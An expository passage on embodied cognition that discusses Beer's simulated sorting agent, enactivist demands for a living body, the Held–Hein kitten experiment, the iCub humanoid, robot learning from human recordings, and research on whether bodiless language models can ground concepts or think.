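The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a more cautious alternative, in which cognition might take place in the brain while making heavy use of things outside it. In the same way, a person who chops down a tree uses an axe, but the axe does not become part of the person. For Beer's agent, this view and the constitutive claim predict the same movements, and both predict that the agent would stop sorting if an engineer removed its sideways movement. No experiment on the agent could therefore decide between them.

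The body's movement is part of the loop that produces the sorting, so the claim that the body is part of cognition can be defended in this limited sense. A different body or method might also be able to sort the shapes.

### A replaceable part or a unique contribution

Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, separates two claims that people often combine. The first, which Clark called extended functionalism, is that the body can be part of a larger mechanism made up of brain, body and surroundings, and that what matters for the mind is how the whole mechanism works. The second is that the details of a particular kind of body contribute something to some mental states that nothing else could. Stapleton (2016), in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, quotes a version of the first claim that Clark called the Larger Mechanism Story, and points out that functionalism already allows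 it because it does not require every part of a mental process to be in the brain.

An experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, which Clark describes, supports the idea of a larger mechanism. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen, moving one block at a time. They looked back at the pattern far more than one might expect, often both before and after picking up a block. When the researchers changed a block's colour while a person was looking elsewhere, the person usually did not notice. People seemed to remember only a colour or a position at any moment and to look again when they needed more, much as a computer fetches an item from memory.

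Clark then imagines three accountants. Ada works quickly through columns of figures by writing intermediate results on paper. Adder, a snake-like creature, follows the same procedure by wriggling on a touch screen. Odder does in its head some of the steps that the other two do on paper or on a screen. If the larger mechanism is what counts, all three have the same accounting ability. The body matters, but a different body can replace it if the rest of the system compensates.

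Those who think the body makes a unique contribution to cognition point to perception. People judge distance partly by moving their heads, and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argues that these movements are part of human vision, which therefore needs a human body. Clark replies that a creature with different eyes could compensate through later processing. He finds a unique contribution plausible mainly for the experience of space, because it is hard to imagine hearing a sound as coming from one side while having no idea how to turn or point towards it. But that experience requires only a readiness to act, which creatures with quite different bodies could share.

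Beer's agent fits the larger-mechanism view. Wheels, legs or a cursor on a screen could all produce the same changes in *x*. But a body that moved at half the speed might disrupt the timing the scanning depends on, and the network would need new settings. Beer did not report trying the network in a different body, so his study does not show how much the network would have to change.

How replaceable the body is also depends on how much detail is used to describe its role. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, identifies this as a problem for arguments that rely on two systems having the same function. A program that compares two numbers can do the same thing as the agent without a body if the agent's function is just to separate wide objects from narrow ones. But if its function is to separate them by scanning and overshooting, only something with a moving body, or a simulation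 of one, can do it. Functionalism alone does not determine which description is right.

According to Dove, Shapiro also objects that this defense of the body's role gives up much of what made embodiment interesting. The body would matter only because it carries out certain operations, and anything else that carried them out would matter equally.

### A body made of equations

The body in Beer's study is simulated, along with the eye and the falling objects. Clark defines a body as whatever a system uses to sense, to act and to pass some of its work on to its surroundings, and he explicitly allows for bodies in virtual worlds. By this definition, a cognitive system might need a body and still consist entirely of software.

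The case for accepting a simulated body is stronger for sorting than for walking. One can object in both cases that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated rimless wheel goes nowhere and a simulated agent perhaps perceives nothing. But sorting, unlike walking, only requires responding differently to different inputs, and Beer's program actually does that.

Beer compared the agent to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which do not exist but make the laws of motion easier to understand. He did not present it as proof that software can have a mind. He also chose everything in the agent's world, which contained one clean-edged object at a time, falling at a constant speed. Brooks would have objected that this left out the hard part. The evolutionary search found the useful cue, width, without instruction from Beer, but little else in that world could have worked.

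### The demand for a living body

Some enactive theorists would reject both Beer's simulated body and a physical copy of it. Dove distinguishes several strands of the enactive account. One explains perception by how sensations change as a creature moves, and Beer's agent illustrates this well. Another starts from living things such as bacteria, which create and maintain themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. On this view, mental processes are a richer form of the same activity.

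Stapleton (2013), in *Steps to a "Properly Embodied" cognitive science*, explains that enactive theorists care about how a system is made as well as how it interacts with the world. They consider sensors and motors insufficient and require the system to be adaptive and autonomous, meaning that its own processes build and sustain it. Ziemke, who had distinguished grades of embodiment, later argued for this view and proposed that roboticists look to the bodies of living organisms.

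Beer's agent does not come close to meeting this demand. It builds none of its own parts, and nothing happens to it if it misses every circle. Catching circles mattered only because Beer's scoring rule rewarded it. Beer adopted Maturana and Varela's idea that perception is a disturbance of a system's own activity, but his agent lacks the self-production they considered essential to life.

Stapleton uses interoception to explain why the inside of the body should matter. Interoception is the sense of the body's internal condition, including pain, temperature and signals from the organs. In a model by the neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar, the brain quickly guesses what an object is and fills in the details from past experience, including how the body reacted. The object's value to the perceiver therefore affects perception from an early stage. Stapleton infers that an artificial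 system with values of its own may need something that functions like an internal body.

This is a reason to take the internal body seriously in explaining human perception, but it does not show that the internal body is the only possible source of values. The phrase "functions like" is also compatible with functionalism, because a programmer could simulate an agent that stops when its energy supply runs out. Stapleton answers that the fine details of physiology may matter so much that nobody can separate the procedure from the material that carries it out. If so, an engineer could not copy human cognition without copying a good deal of human biology. Whether this is true remains an empirical question, and Beer's agent is too simple to help answer it.

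The agent shows that a system can sort objects by acting on them without maintaining itself. An enactive theorist can reply that sorting is not cognition when nothing is at stake for the sorter, but that again makes the demand for self-maintenance true by definition. A testable version would be that systems with something to lose cope better with unplanned situations. Beer's agent did badly in one such situation, when it caught objects about 40 units wide that it should have treated as diamonds. The search had never included objects of that width, and adding them would be a more obvious remedy than giving the agent a metabolism.

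## The iCub: a humanoid built to learn through its own movement

Beer's agent got its skill from an evolutionary search and learned nothing while catching circles. The designers of the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, wanted it to gain its knowledge during its lifetime, by moving about and handling things. Their plan depends on the idea that acting teaches something that watching does not. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment on kittens.

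### One kitten walks and the other rides

Richard Held and Alan Hein described the experiment in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens and kept eight of the pairs in darkness until the kittens were between 8 and 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked around a central post. The other sat in a small gondola on the other side, and a linkage made the gondola copy the walking kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the kitten in the harness changed its view by walking.

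Held and Hein gave the kittens three tests:

- *Paw placement:* when somebody lowers a normal kitten towards a surface, it stretches out its forepaws to meet it.
- *Blinking:* a normal kitten blinks at an object that comes quickly towards its face.
- *The visual cliff:* the kitten stands on a narrow bridge across a sheet of glass. A patterned surface lies just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. A kitten that can see depth steps down on the shallow side.

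After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens passed all three tests. On the cliff they chose the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the riders chose each side about equally often. The riders also failed the other two tests, but they caught up within days once they could run about in the light.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens passed the paw and cliff tests with the eye they had used while walking but failed both with the other eye, so the riders' failure was not a general reluctance to move.

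Held's team found a similar effect in people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked learned to correct for the shift, while people in wheelchairs did not, even when they controlled the chair themselves. The team concluded that people have to practise the kind of movement that needs correcting. If so, a robot that learns by moving around a room on wheels might still have to learn to walk through it.

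### Movement or attention?

Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Bermejo and colleagues report that several found people adapted equally well whether they moved themselves or someone else moved them, and that some found people adapted without any movement.

Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that the riding kittens had simply paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track. Others sat in a go-cart that they could move by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group walked during the sessions, but both later distinguished the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one. Kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing to hold their attention did not distinguish the two sides.

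Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that the attentive kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could have learned how their own movements changed what they saw. But by their account, kittens in every condition could do this, including those that failed. The reply therefore works only if an interesting scene made the kittens look around more, which is close to the attention explanation. The experiment with separate eyes does not settle the question either, because a kitten may pay less attention whenever it is riding, whichever eye is open.

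It is also possible that the riders saw just as well as the walkers but had not learned to connect what they saw with their paw movements. Held and Hein's three tests all measure a movement, so they cannot rule this out.

A further difficulty is that the rider loses two things at once, control over what it sees and the regular visual effects of its leg movements. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate the two with 35 pairs of blindfolded adults. Each person held a device that turned the distance to an object into vibration. Both devices were on the same bar, so when one person swept the bar past two objects, the other person's hand moved the same way and received the same vibrations. The task was to say which object was wider. The results gave no sign that controlling the movement helped. But these adults had learned to judge widths long before, and several said they had used strategies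 that did not involve spatial perception. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an infant or a robot first learns to perceive.

Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three roles that movement might have in learning to perceive. It might help without being necessary, be a necessary cause, or be part of the learning process itself. Held believed it was necessary. The results of Walk and colleagues suggest that, at least for seeing depth, walking helps kittens learn but isn't necessary.

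### How the designers chose the body

RobotCub, the European project that created the iCub, started in September 2004 and ran for 65 months, according to *icub history* from the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), where the robot's development continued. The project had eleven partners and €8.5 million in funding, about a quarter of it for giving copies of the robot to other laboratories.

The project took the enactive approach. Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010), in *The iCub humanoid robot*, argue that a humanoid has to act in its environment to know it, and that knowing it means understanding what actions lead to, such as a glass breaking when it falls. If so, the designer has to start from the actions that matter most for knowledge and build a body that can perform them. The iCub is about 1 metre tall, weighs 22 kilograms and has 53 degrees of freedom:

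| Part of the body | Degrees of freedom | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Two hands | 9 each | Grasping and turning small objects |
| Two arms | 7 each | Reaching a point from several directions |
| Head | 6 (three in the neck, three for the eyes) | Choosing what to look at and following it |
| Torso | 3 | Reaching further, especially while sitting |
| Two legs | 6 each | Crawling to objects and sitting down beside them |

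The head, torso, arms and hands have 41 of the iCub's 53 degrees of freedom. Metta and colleagues gave priority to the hands because they think people learn what objects are mainly by handling them, and that language may have originated in handling things too. Each hand has 19 joints but only nine motors, most of which sit in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons (Natale, Bartolozzi and colleagues, *iCub*, 2017). The thumb, index and middle fingers do most of the delicate work. One motor bends the ring and little fingers together, mainly to support a grip.

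The designers chose crawling over walking because it is easier to control, and it still lets the robot fetch things and explore. Crawling also gives the robot a way to learn where its body ends, since its surroundings change as it moves while its body stays much the same.

The iCub has two cameras for eyes, microphones, motion sensors for balance, force sensors in its limbs, and position sensors in its joints. The team later covered most of the body with a soft skin that measures pressure.

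In other respects the iCub is unlike a child. In 2010 it had no battery. A cable supplied its power and connected it to computers that did the heavier calculations. Although the project took its theory from the emergent approach, much of the robot's computation ran outside its body, as Shakey's did. Its body also does not grow, although Metta and colleagues include growth among the factors fundamental to cognitive development.

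### What the robot starts with

Infants start life with some abilities. Metta and colleagues point out that a newborn's muscles already work in groups, so it has far fewer movements to control separately. They also cite evidence that infants can perceive objects and how they move, simple geometry and number, and other people from an early age.

An infant also needs a reason to move. Metta and colleagues define an action as a movement that a motivated subject starts, with a goal and a prediction of what will happen. They describe two kinds of motive. The exploratory motive leads an infant to discover what things do and what its own body can do. The social motive brings it into contact with people, who keep it safe and from whom it can learn.

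By 2010 the iCub had several layers of basic skill. The lowest produced rhythmic movements and simple responses to force. Others directed its gaze, moved its hand to a chosen point and closed the hand on an object. The reaching program calculated joint angles that would put the hand there without hitting obstacles or exceeding the joints' limits.

Engineers designed much of what the iCub starts with, which is awkward for a project whose leaders had criticised symbolic systems for building in the programmer's assumptions. They can fairly reply that infants also start with a good deal, supplied by evolution. But then in both approaches some of the system's knowledge doesn't come from its own learning, and the two sides disagree about how much and what kind.

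### Does humanlike understanding need a humanlike body?

Vernon and colleagues had written that a robot probably needs a body resembling a living one for its understanding to match that of humans. Metta and colleagues give a reason, arguing that to interact with people, a humanoid must share their representations and ways of moving, and "perhaps, even kinematics and degrees of freedom".

The argument relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. A chair affords sitting only to somebody of a suitable height. If people understand objects partly through their affordances, a robot that cannot sit or grasp will categorize objects differently than people do and may misunderstand what people are doing.

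Metta and colleagues support this with research on the brain. Some neurons in a monkey's motor areas fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it merely looks at the object. Others, called mirror neurons, fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. If monkeys and people understand an action through the same brain systems they would use to perform it, a robot without hands could not understand grasping in this way.

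One of the project's own experiments shows that the match does not have to be complete. Researchers scanned the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth as they listened to sounds such as scissors cutting paper. The sounds of familiar actions activated similar motor and related areas in both groups, although the blind participants had never seen anyone perform those actions. People whose senses differ greatly can therefore process other people's actions in much the same way. But the blind participants had human hands, so the experiment does not show how well a creature with a different kind of body would process human actions.

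To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give the same learning program several different bodies, let each robot develop, and compare how well the robots understood people. A set of iCubs is poorly suited to this because their bodies are nearly the same. That similarity let laboratories share programs and compare results, but it also meant the results could not show how much the shape of the body mattered.

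### What the iCub learned

In *Learning the Skill of Archery by a Humanoid Robot iCub* (2010), Kormushev, Calinon and colleagues showed how an iCub could learn from the results of its own actions. They taught the robot to hold a bow and release an arrow, but left it to learn how to aim. After each shot, the system used a camera image to find where the arrow had hit the target. It then adjusted the position of one hand relative to the other and shot again. The robot learned to hit the centre from 3.5 metres away in eight trials.

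The learning program used the fact that the best possible result was known. Suppose raising one hand by 1 centimetre moved the arrow 10 centimetres up the target, and the arrow was still 5 centimetres too low. The program would then raise the hand by another half centimetre. In practice, it did this in several directions at once by combining the effects of earlier changes.

The robot learned a regularity in its own interaction with the world, as the emergent approach predicts. With longer arms or a stiffer bow, it would have had to relearn at least part of the skill. But it needed only eight shots because the researchers had simplified the problem. They had chosen the goal, written the program that recognised the arrow and supplied a separate one to control the arms.

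*Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory* (2012) describes how an iCub learned turn-taking games with a person, whose attention served as part of the reward. The researchers had run an earlier version of the program on KASPAR, a childlike robot with a different and less expressive body. The general learning method could therefore be used in different bodies, even if what one robot learned could not be transferred to the other.

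The project succeeded as a way of sharing equipment. By 2017 laboratories in Europe and elsewhere had 35 iCubs, and 243 developers had contributed to the software. The project was much less successful in its scientific aims. In an early paper also titled *iCub*, the designers hoped that the robot would eventually have the cognitive abilities of a child of two and a half. RobotCub aimed for it to use gestures to express a simple understanding of its surroundings, gained through handling things, imitation and social contact. No iCub has come close to the general abilities of a small child. In 2010 Metta and colleagues called their research programme "far from being completed". Thirteen years after the project began, Vice's *This Slightly Haunting Childlike Robot Has Helped Scientists Crowdsource Research* still presented an iCub clearing a table as a feat.

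This failure doesn't refute the emergent approach, because the iCub had far less experience than a child, a simpler body, and learning methods that researchers have since improved on. But it means the project cannot count as evidence that a childlike body leads to childlike understanding.

Researchers still use the robot to study development. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) transfers babies' recorded movements to a simulated iCub and a physical one, whose skin now has 4,000 pressure receptors, to estimate what a baby sees and feels as it moves. The robot copies the babies' movements instead of generating its own, so it is closer to the riding kitten than to the walking one.

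### Can a robot develop faster than it interacts?

Vernon and colleagues argued that a system that learns by interacting can develop no faster than the interaction happens. This is true of a single physical robot, but a computer can simulate thousands of robots at once and use all their experience to train one controller.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot using 4,096 simulated copies of it on one graphics processor. Training for uneven ground took about 20 minutes, and the controller then worked on the physical robot. The amount of experience in one hour of training follows from their settings:

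1. In each round of training, every simulated robot made 24 decisions, each covering 0.02 seconds. That is 0.48 seconds of experience per robot.
2. There were 1,500 rounds, so each robot gained 720 seconds, or 12 minutes, of experience.
3. For 4,096 robots, this comes to 49,152 minutes, or about 819 robot-hours.
4. This took 20 minutes, so an hour of training at the same rate would contain about 2,460 robot-hours.

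A single physical robot would need 102 days of continuous practice to gain as much experience, or about ten months at eight hours a day.

Part of the claim still holds, because running more simulated robots side by side provides more examples of short events but does not make a long event shorter. Each simulated robot went through 12 minutes of experience in 20 minutes of real time, so it was slower than a real one. At this rate, a robot learning to anticipate something that takes an hour would need 100 minutes to experience it once. A simulator can run faster than real time if it has fewer robots or a simpler world to calculate, so this limit comes from computing power rather than from learning itself.

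A defender of the emergent approach can object that saving this time requires someone to write a simulator first, describing in advance how legs, joints and ground behave. Designers can do this well enough for a rigid leg on hard ground, but it is much harder for crumpled clothing or a person's reactions. A robot that learns turn-taking from a real person still has to wait for the person to take a turn.

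Once a controller has learned to walk, engineers can install it in a new robot of the same design, which then walks without having practised. This contradicts Vernon and colleagues, who also held that nobody could start an emergent system in an advanced state. In Ziemke's terms, the controller has a history of interaction that the new body lacks.

### Must a robot act for itself in order to learn?

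The quickest way to give a robot varied experience of the real world is to record people doing the work. Often a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer stores the robot's sensor readings and the commands it receives. A network then learns to reproduce the commands. Hoffmann and Patni compare a robot trained this way to the kitten in the gondola, because somebody else decides where it goes.

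Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that the riding kitten had no access to the walking kitten's motor commands, whereas a robot's recordings can include the operator's. The robot can therefore learn which command goes with which view. It still cannot try a different command to see what happens, and they conclude that learning without this freedom is "bound to be inefficient". They also argue that the operator and the robot should see the scene from the same viewpoint. If the operator watches from across the room while the robot's camera is on its head, the operator may respond to things the robot cannot see.

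A robot policy that the technology company Xiaomi released in July 2026 is a demanding test of this comparison. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a first stage of training that involved no robot. People used handheld grippers to carry out tasks in homes, offices, shops and factories, while devices recorded the grippers' movements and the view from cameras. The recordings total more than 100,000 hours. A vision-language model labelled each short clip with a description of what had changed in the scene, and the policy learned to predict the gripper movements that would produce a described change.

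In the second stage, the policy trained on about 10,000 hours of further recordings, most of them from Xiaomi's own robots. This taught it to control robot arms and to follow ordinary instructions.

To find out what the handheld recordings contributed, the researchers trained several versions with different amounts of them, up to about 20,000 hours, and then gave every version the same second stage. They tested the versions on physical robots in unfamiliar places, where the robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The second stage had included these tasks, but not these rooms or objects.

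| Handheld recordings used | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The policy did not try out any actions of its own during training. It put away the shoes 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, but never succeeded without them.

New tasks also required few demonstrations. According to Xiaomi (2026), the policy reached 75% success at packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing boxes with an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task. An earlier policy, π0.5, reached 40% with the same demonstrations. Each policy had only ten attempts per task, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but the overall difference is large.

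These results count strongly against the claim that a learner must act for itself. They do not show that a body is unnecessary, because every recording came from a person with hands who could feel the object and correct a bad grip. The match between bodies mattered too. People used grippers rather than their bare fingers, and the researchers described every arm movement relative to the gripper's current position, so that the same numbers meant the same motion on different machines. (Whether one policy can control many kinds of robot is a separate question.)

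Hoffmann and Patni's charge of inefficiency is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience, somewhat less than the policy received in its best version of the test. In that time the child has learned not only to put away shoes but also to walk, talk, dress and play. Hoffmann and Patni would expect this difference, but many things other than acting for oneself could explain it, including what infants have from birth.

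A robot's own attempts should also help because a person making a recording rarely makes the mistakes that a half-trained robot makes. If the robot grips a box slightly off centre, it may face a situation that none of its recordings contain, and its next movement may make things worse. If each step of a task carries a 2% chance of an error from which the robot cannot recover, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. By practising, the robot encounters its own errors and can learn to recover from them.

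Experiments support this. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence started with a policy trained largely on demonstrations and had robots practise tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. A second network estimated how well each attempt was going, and further training favoured the actions that turned out better than expected. After this training, on some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much in a given time and failed about half as often. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2024) reports that 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on a physical robot doubled the average success rate compared with imitation and made the robot 1.8 times as fast.

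In both experiments people sometimes took over to correct the robot, so not all of the improvement came from its own trial and error. Still, the results fit the weakest of the roles Bermejo and colleagues distinguish. Acting for itself makes a robot faster and more reliable, but a robot can acquire a useful skill from recordings of what others did.

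## Language models: learned systems without a body

A language model learns from what people have written, whereas Xiaomi's robot policy learned from recordings of what people did with their hands. The model is a neural network, and during training a program has it predict the next word or part of a word in passages of text, then adjusts its connections to make the right continuation more likely. Developers then train it further on example answers, on people's judgements of its answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. None of this requires a body, although many models now train on images as well as text.

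Vernon and colleagues counted neural networks as emergent systems and held that emergent systems must have bodies. Language models put those two statements in conflict. On the points of contrast between the approaches, they fall on both sides:

| Point of contrast | Language model | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its internal states | Training; no designer writes them | Emergent |
| Whether people can read those states | Not directly, because they are long lists of numbers | Emergent |
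| Timing | Can wait indefinitely between inputs | Symbolic |
| Starting point | A copy has all the original's skills at once | Symbolic |
| Source of its knowledge | Mostly records of what other people wrote | Symbolic |
| Body | None | Symbolic |

### Three ways to classify them

One way to remove the conflict is to call language models symbolic in spirit, since the symbolic approach never required a body. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) supports this by arguing that language already consists of separate symbols combined according to rules, so any model that processes it correctly must perform some kind of symbolic operation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models as purely connectionist but reports that symbolic representations have emerged inside them.

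The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic argument against treating networks this way. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system explains this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, whereas a network might learn one and not the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) maintains that connectionists have yet to answer them. But even if language models contain symbols, no programmer chose them. So calling the models symbolic would support the view that a body is optional, but not the old method of writing knowledge in by hand.

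One could also accept that language models are emergent and conclude that emergent systems do not need bodies. Some defenders of the emergent approach, however, would not count language models as emergent. The survey by Vernon and colleagues quotes the psychologist Mark Bickhard, who rejected both symbol processing and "passive connectionist activation vectors" as a basis for cognition. In his view, cognition requires a system that maintains itself, which again makes the need for a body a matter of definition.

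Language models may also draw on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text. People write that ice is slippery because they have slipped on it, and a model can learn the sentence without having a body. *Language writ large* takes a related view. It holds that the models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that constraints inherent in human language at scale account for some of their apparent coherence and depth. If the models do rely on writers' experience, they should do well on matters that people write about in detail and badly on matters that people know through their bodies but rarely put into words.

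### Mathematics without a body

AI without a body has achieved most in mathematics, where mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters to a proof. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-3, an early model, could solve school exam problems by writing out the steps. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder test. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

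Those problems already had answers. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Nobody had been able to prove this before. A computer checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also made with AI in November.

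If cognition means functioning effectively in circumstances that a system's designers did not plan for, finding the Yang–Mills proof is a strong example of it. Nobody could have built the proof into a system in advance, because nobody had it. Chess programs, by contrast, played a game whose rules and methods of play their designers understood. A defender of the emergent approach can fairly reply that mathematics, like chess, suits a system without a body unusually well, and that the proofs are not evidence about walking or grasping.

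The proofs also fit the idea of borrowed embodiment. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas from bodily ones, for instance by thinking of a set as a container. The AI proof owed a good deal to the work of earlier mathematicians, which the committee said had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). Perhaps no system could have found the proof if people with bodies had not developed the subject first. But the symbolic conclusion requires only that the system that found it did not need a body of its own, and it did not.

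### What text leaves out

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing whether a language model's concepts differ measurably from those of a grounded system. If they don't, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences across about 4,442 English words, using two existing sets of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced what a word stands for through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, a person might rate how much they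 experience a flower by smelling it and how much by moving their torso.

The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, four times each. They changed one phrase to ask how much human beings experienced something through their senses, because a model asked about its own experience would answer that it had no body. The study therefore measures what the models can report about human experience, and a system might report this well without having any experience itself.

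For each quality, the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Testing four models on seven non-bodily qualities required 28 comparisons.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons | Matches at human level | Matches by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

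Only GPT-4 matched people on any of the sensory or motor ratings. Its ratings for touch, vision and actions of the hand and arm agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings agreed with one another. This is less remarkable than it sounds because people's ratings vary a good deal, and an answer close to the average will usually agree with an individual better than another individual's answer does.

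GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for the qualities most closely related to vision. That relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images. If images do explain the improvement, a model can learn some of what text leaves out from pictures, without a body that acts.

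The gap in motor ratings may exist because people write less about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on moving. People also find actions harder to rate. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, so that "table" might mean furniture in one and rows of data in another. The average correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's was about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. This lower agreement on actions cannot explain the whole motor gap that Xu and colleagues found, because they judged the models against the level of agreement people reached. When GPT-4 was given the context, its ratings matched people's reasonably well.

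Further training can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings and tested whether it gave similar ratings to words that people rated similarly. The correlation on this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English motor ratings, from 0.11 to 0.35, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But training on a question-and-answer task improved its ratings much less, so part of the gain came from learning the format of the test. The gain also depended entirely on ratings from people, who have bodies.

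The models in the study by Xu and colleagues are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, emotions and internal states, social properties, and word associations, then compared the pattern for each noun with the pattern in people's answers. They estimated that the patterns from two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38 and GPT-5.4's was 0.30, and larger models did no better.

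When asked directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and on this task larger models did better. The models therefore contain much of the relevant information, but when answering freely they do not use it as people do.

The leading models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states, but about as many sensory and motor properties overall. This fits Stapleton's emphasis on the inside of the body better than an emphasis on arms and legs. It does not show that the models reason badly about justice, since two people can associate quite different things with a word and still reach the same verdict in a court case.

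### Does thought need the senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines an argument that would rule out thought in language models whatever they achieved:

1. A system can think only if it has, or once had, the capacity to sense.
2. A language model trained only on text has never had that capacity.
3. Therefore it cannot think.

Chalmers rejects the opening premise. He argues that there could in principle be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. Its thoughts would be significantly limited. It might reason about numbers, for example, but it would presumably have no idea what red looks like. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not prove that language models can't think, but he does not conclude that they do.

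The mathematics of 2026 strengthens his case but doesn't settle it, because a proof can pass a computer's check even if its author didn't understand it. A sceptic who raises this objection needs a test of understanding other than success at finding proofs. That test can't simply require senses, because whether understanding requires them is the point in dispute.

A pure thinker's thoughts would also have to be about something, which is the symbol grounding problem that arose with Shakey. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply it to the lists of numbers, called vectors, with which neural networks compute. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

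- *referential:* a connection between an internal state and the thing it is about
- *sensorimotor:* a connection with perception and action
- *relational:* a word's connections with other words
- *communicative:* the common ground that speakers establish in conversation
- *epistemic:* a connection with a store of knowledge, such as a database

Mollo and Millière argue that the problem is about reference, and that reference does not require perception or action. On their account, an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. It gets this function from a selection process that kept it because it carried that information. In animals, this process may be evolution or learning.

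A language model can meet both conditions. What people write about Paris depends on what Paris is like, so a state that tracks the text also carries information about the city. Training on human judgements can then favour states that lead to true answers. Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary for reference nor enough to guarantee it. A possible weakness is that people sometimes reward an answer because it sounds right, and to that extent training selects for pleasing the reader instead of tracking the world. But this problem comes from the feedback, so a robot trained on the same kind of feedback would have it too.

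Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) argue for embodiment in *Generating meaning*, which Hoffmann and Patni cite on the limits of passive AI. They accept that brains, like generative AI, rely on predictive models. But a living creature's survival depends on its actions, so it has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of them. As it acts, it constantly tests its model of the world. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that AI trained passively on data lacks it.

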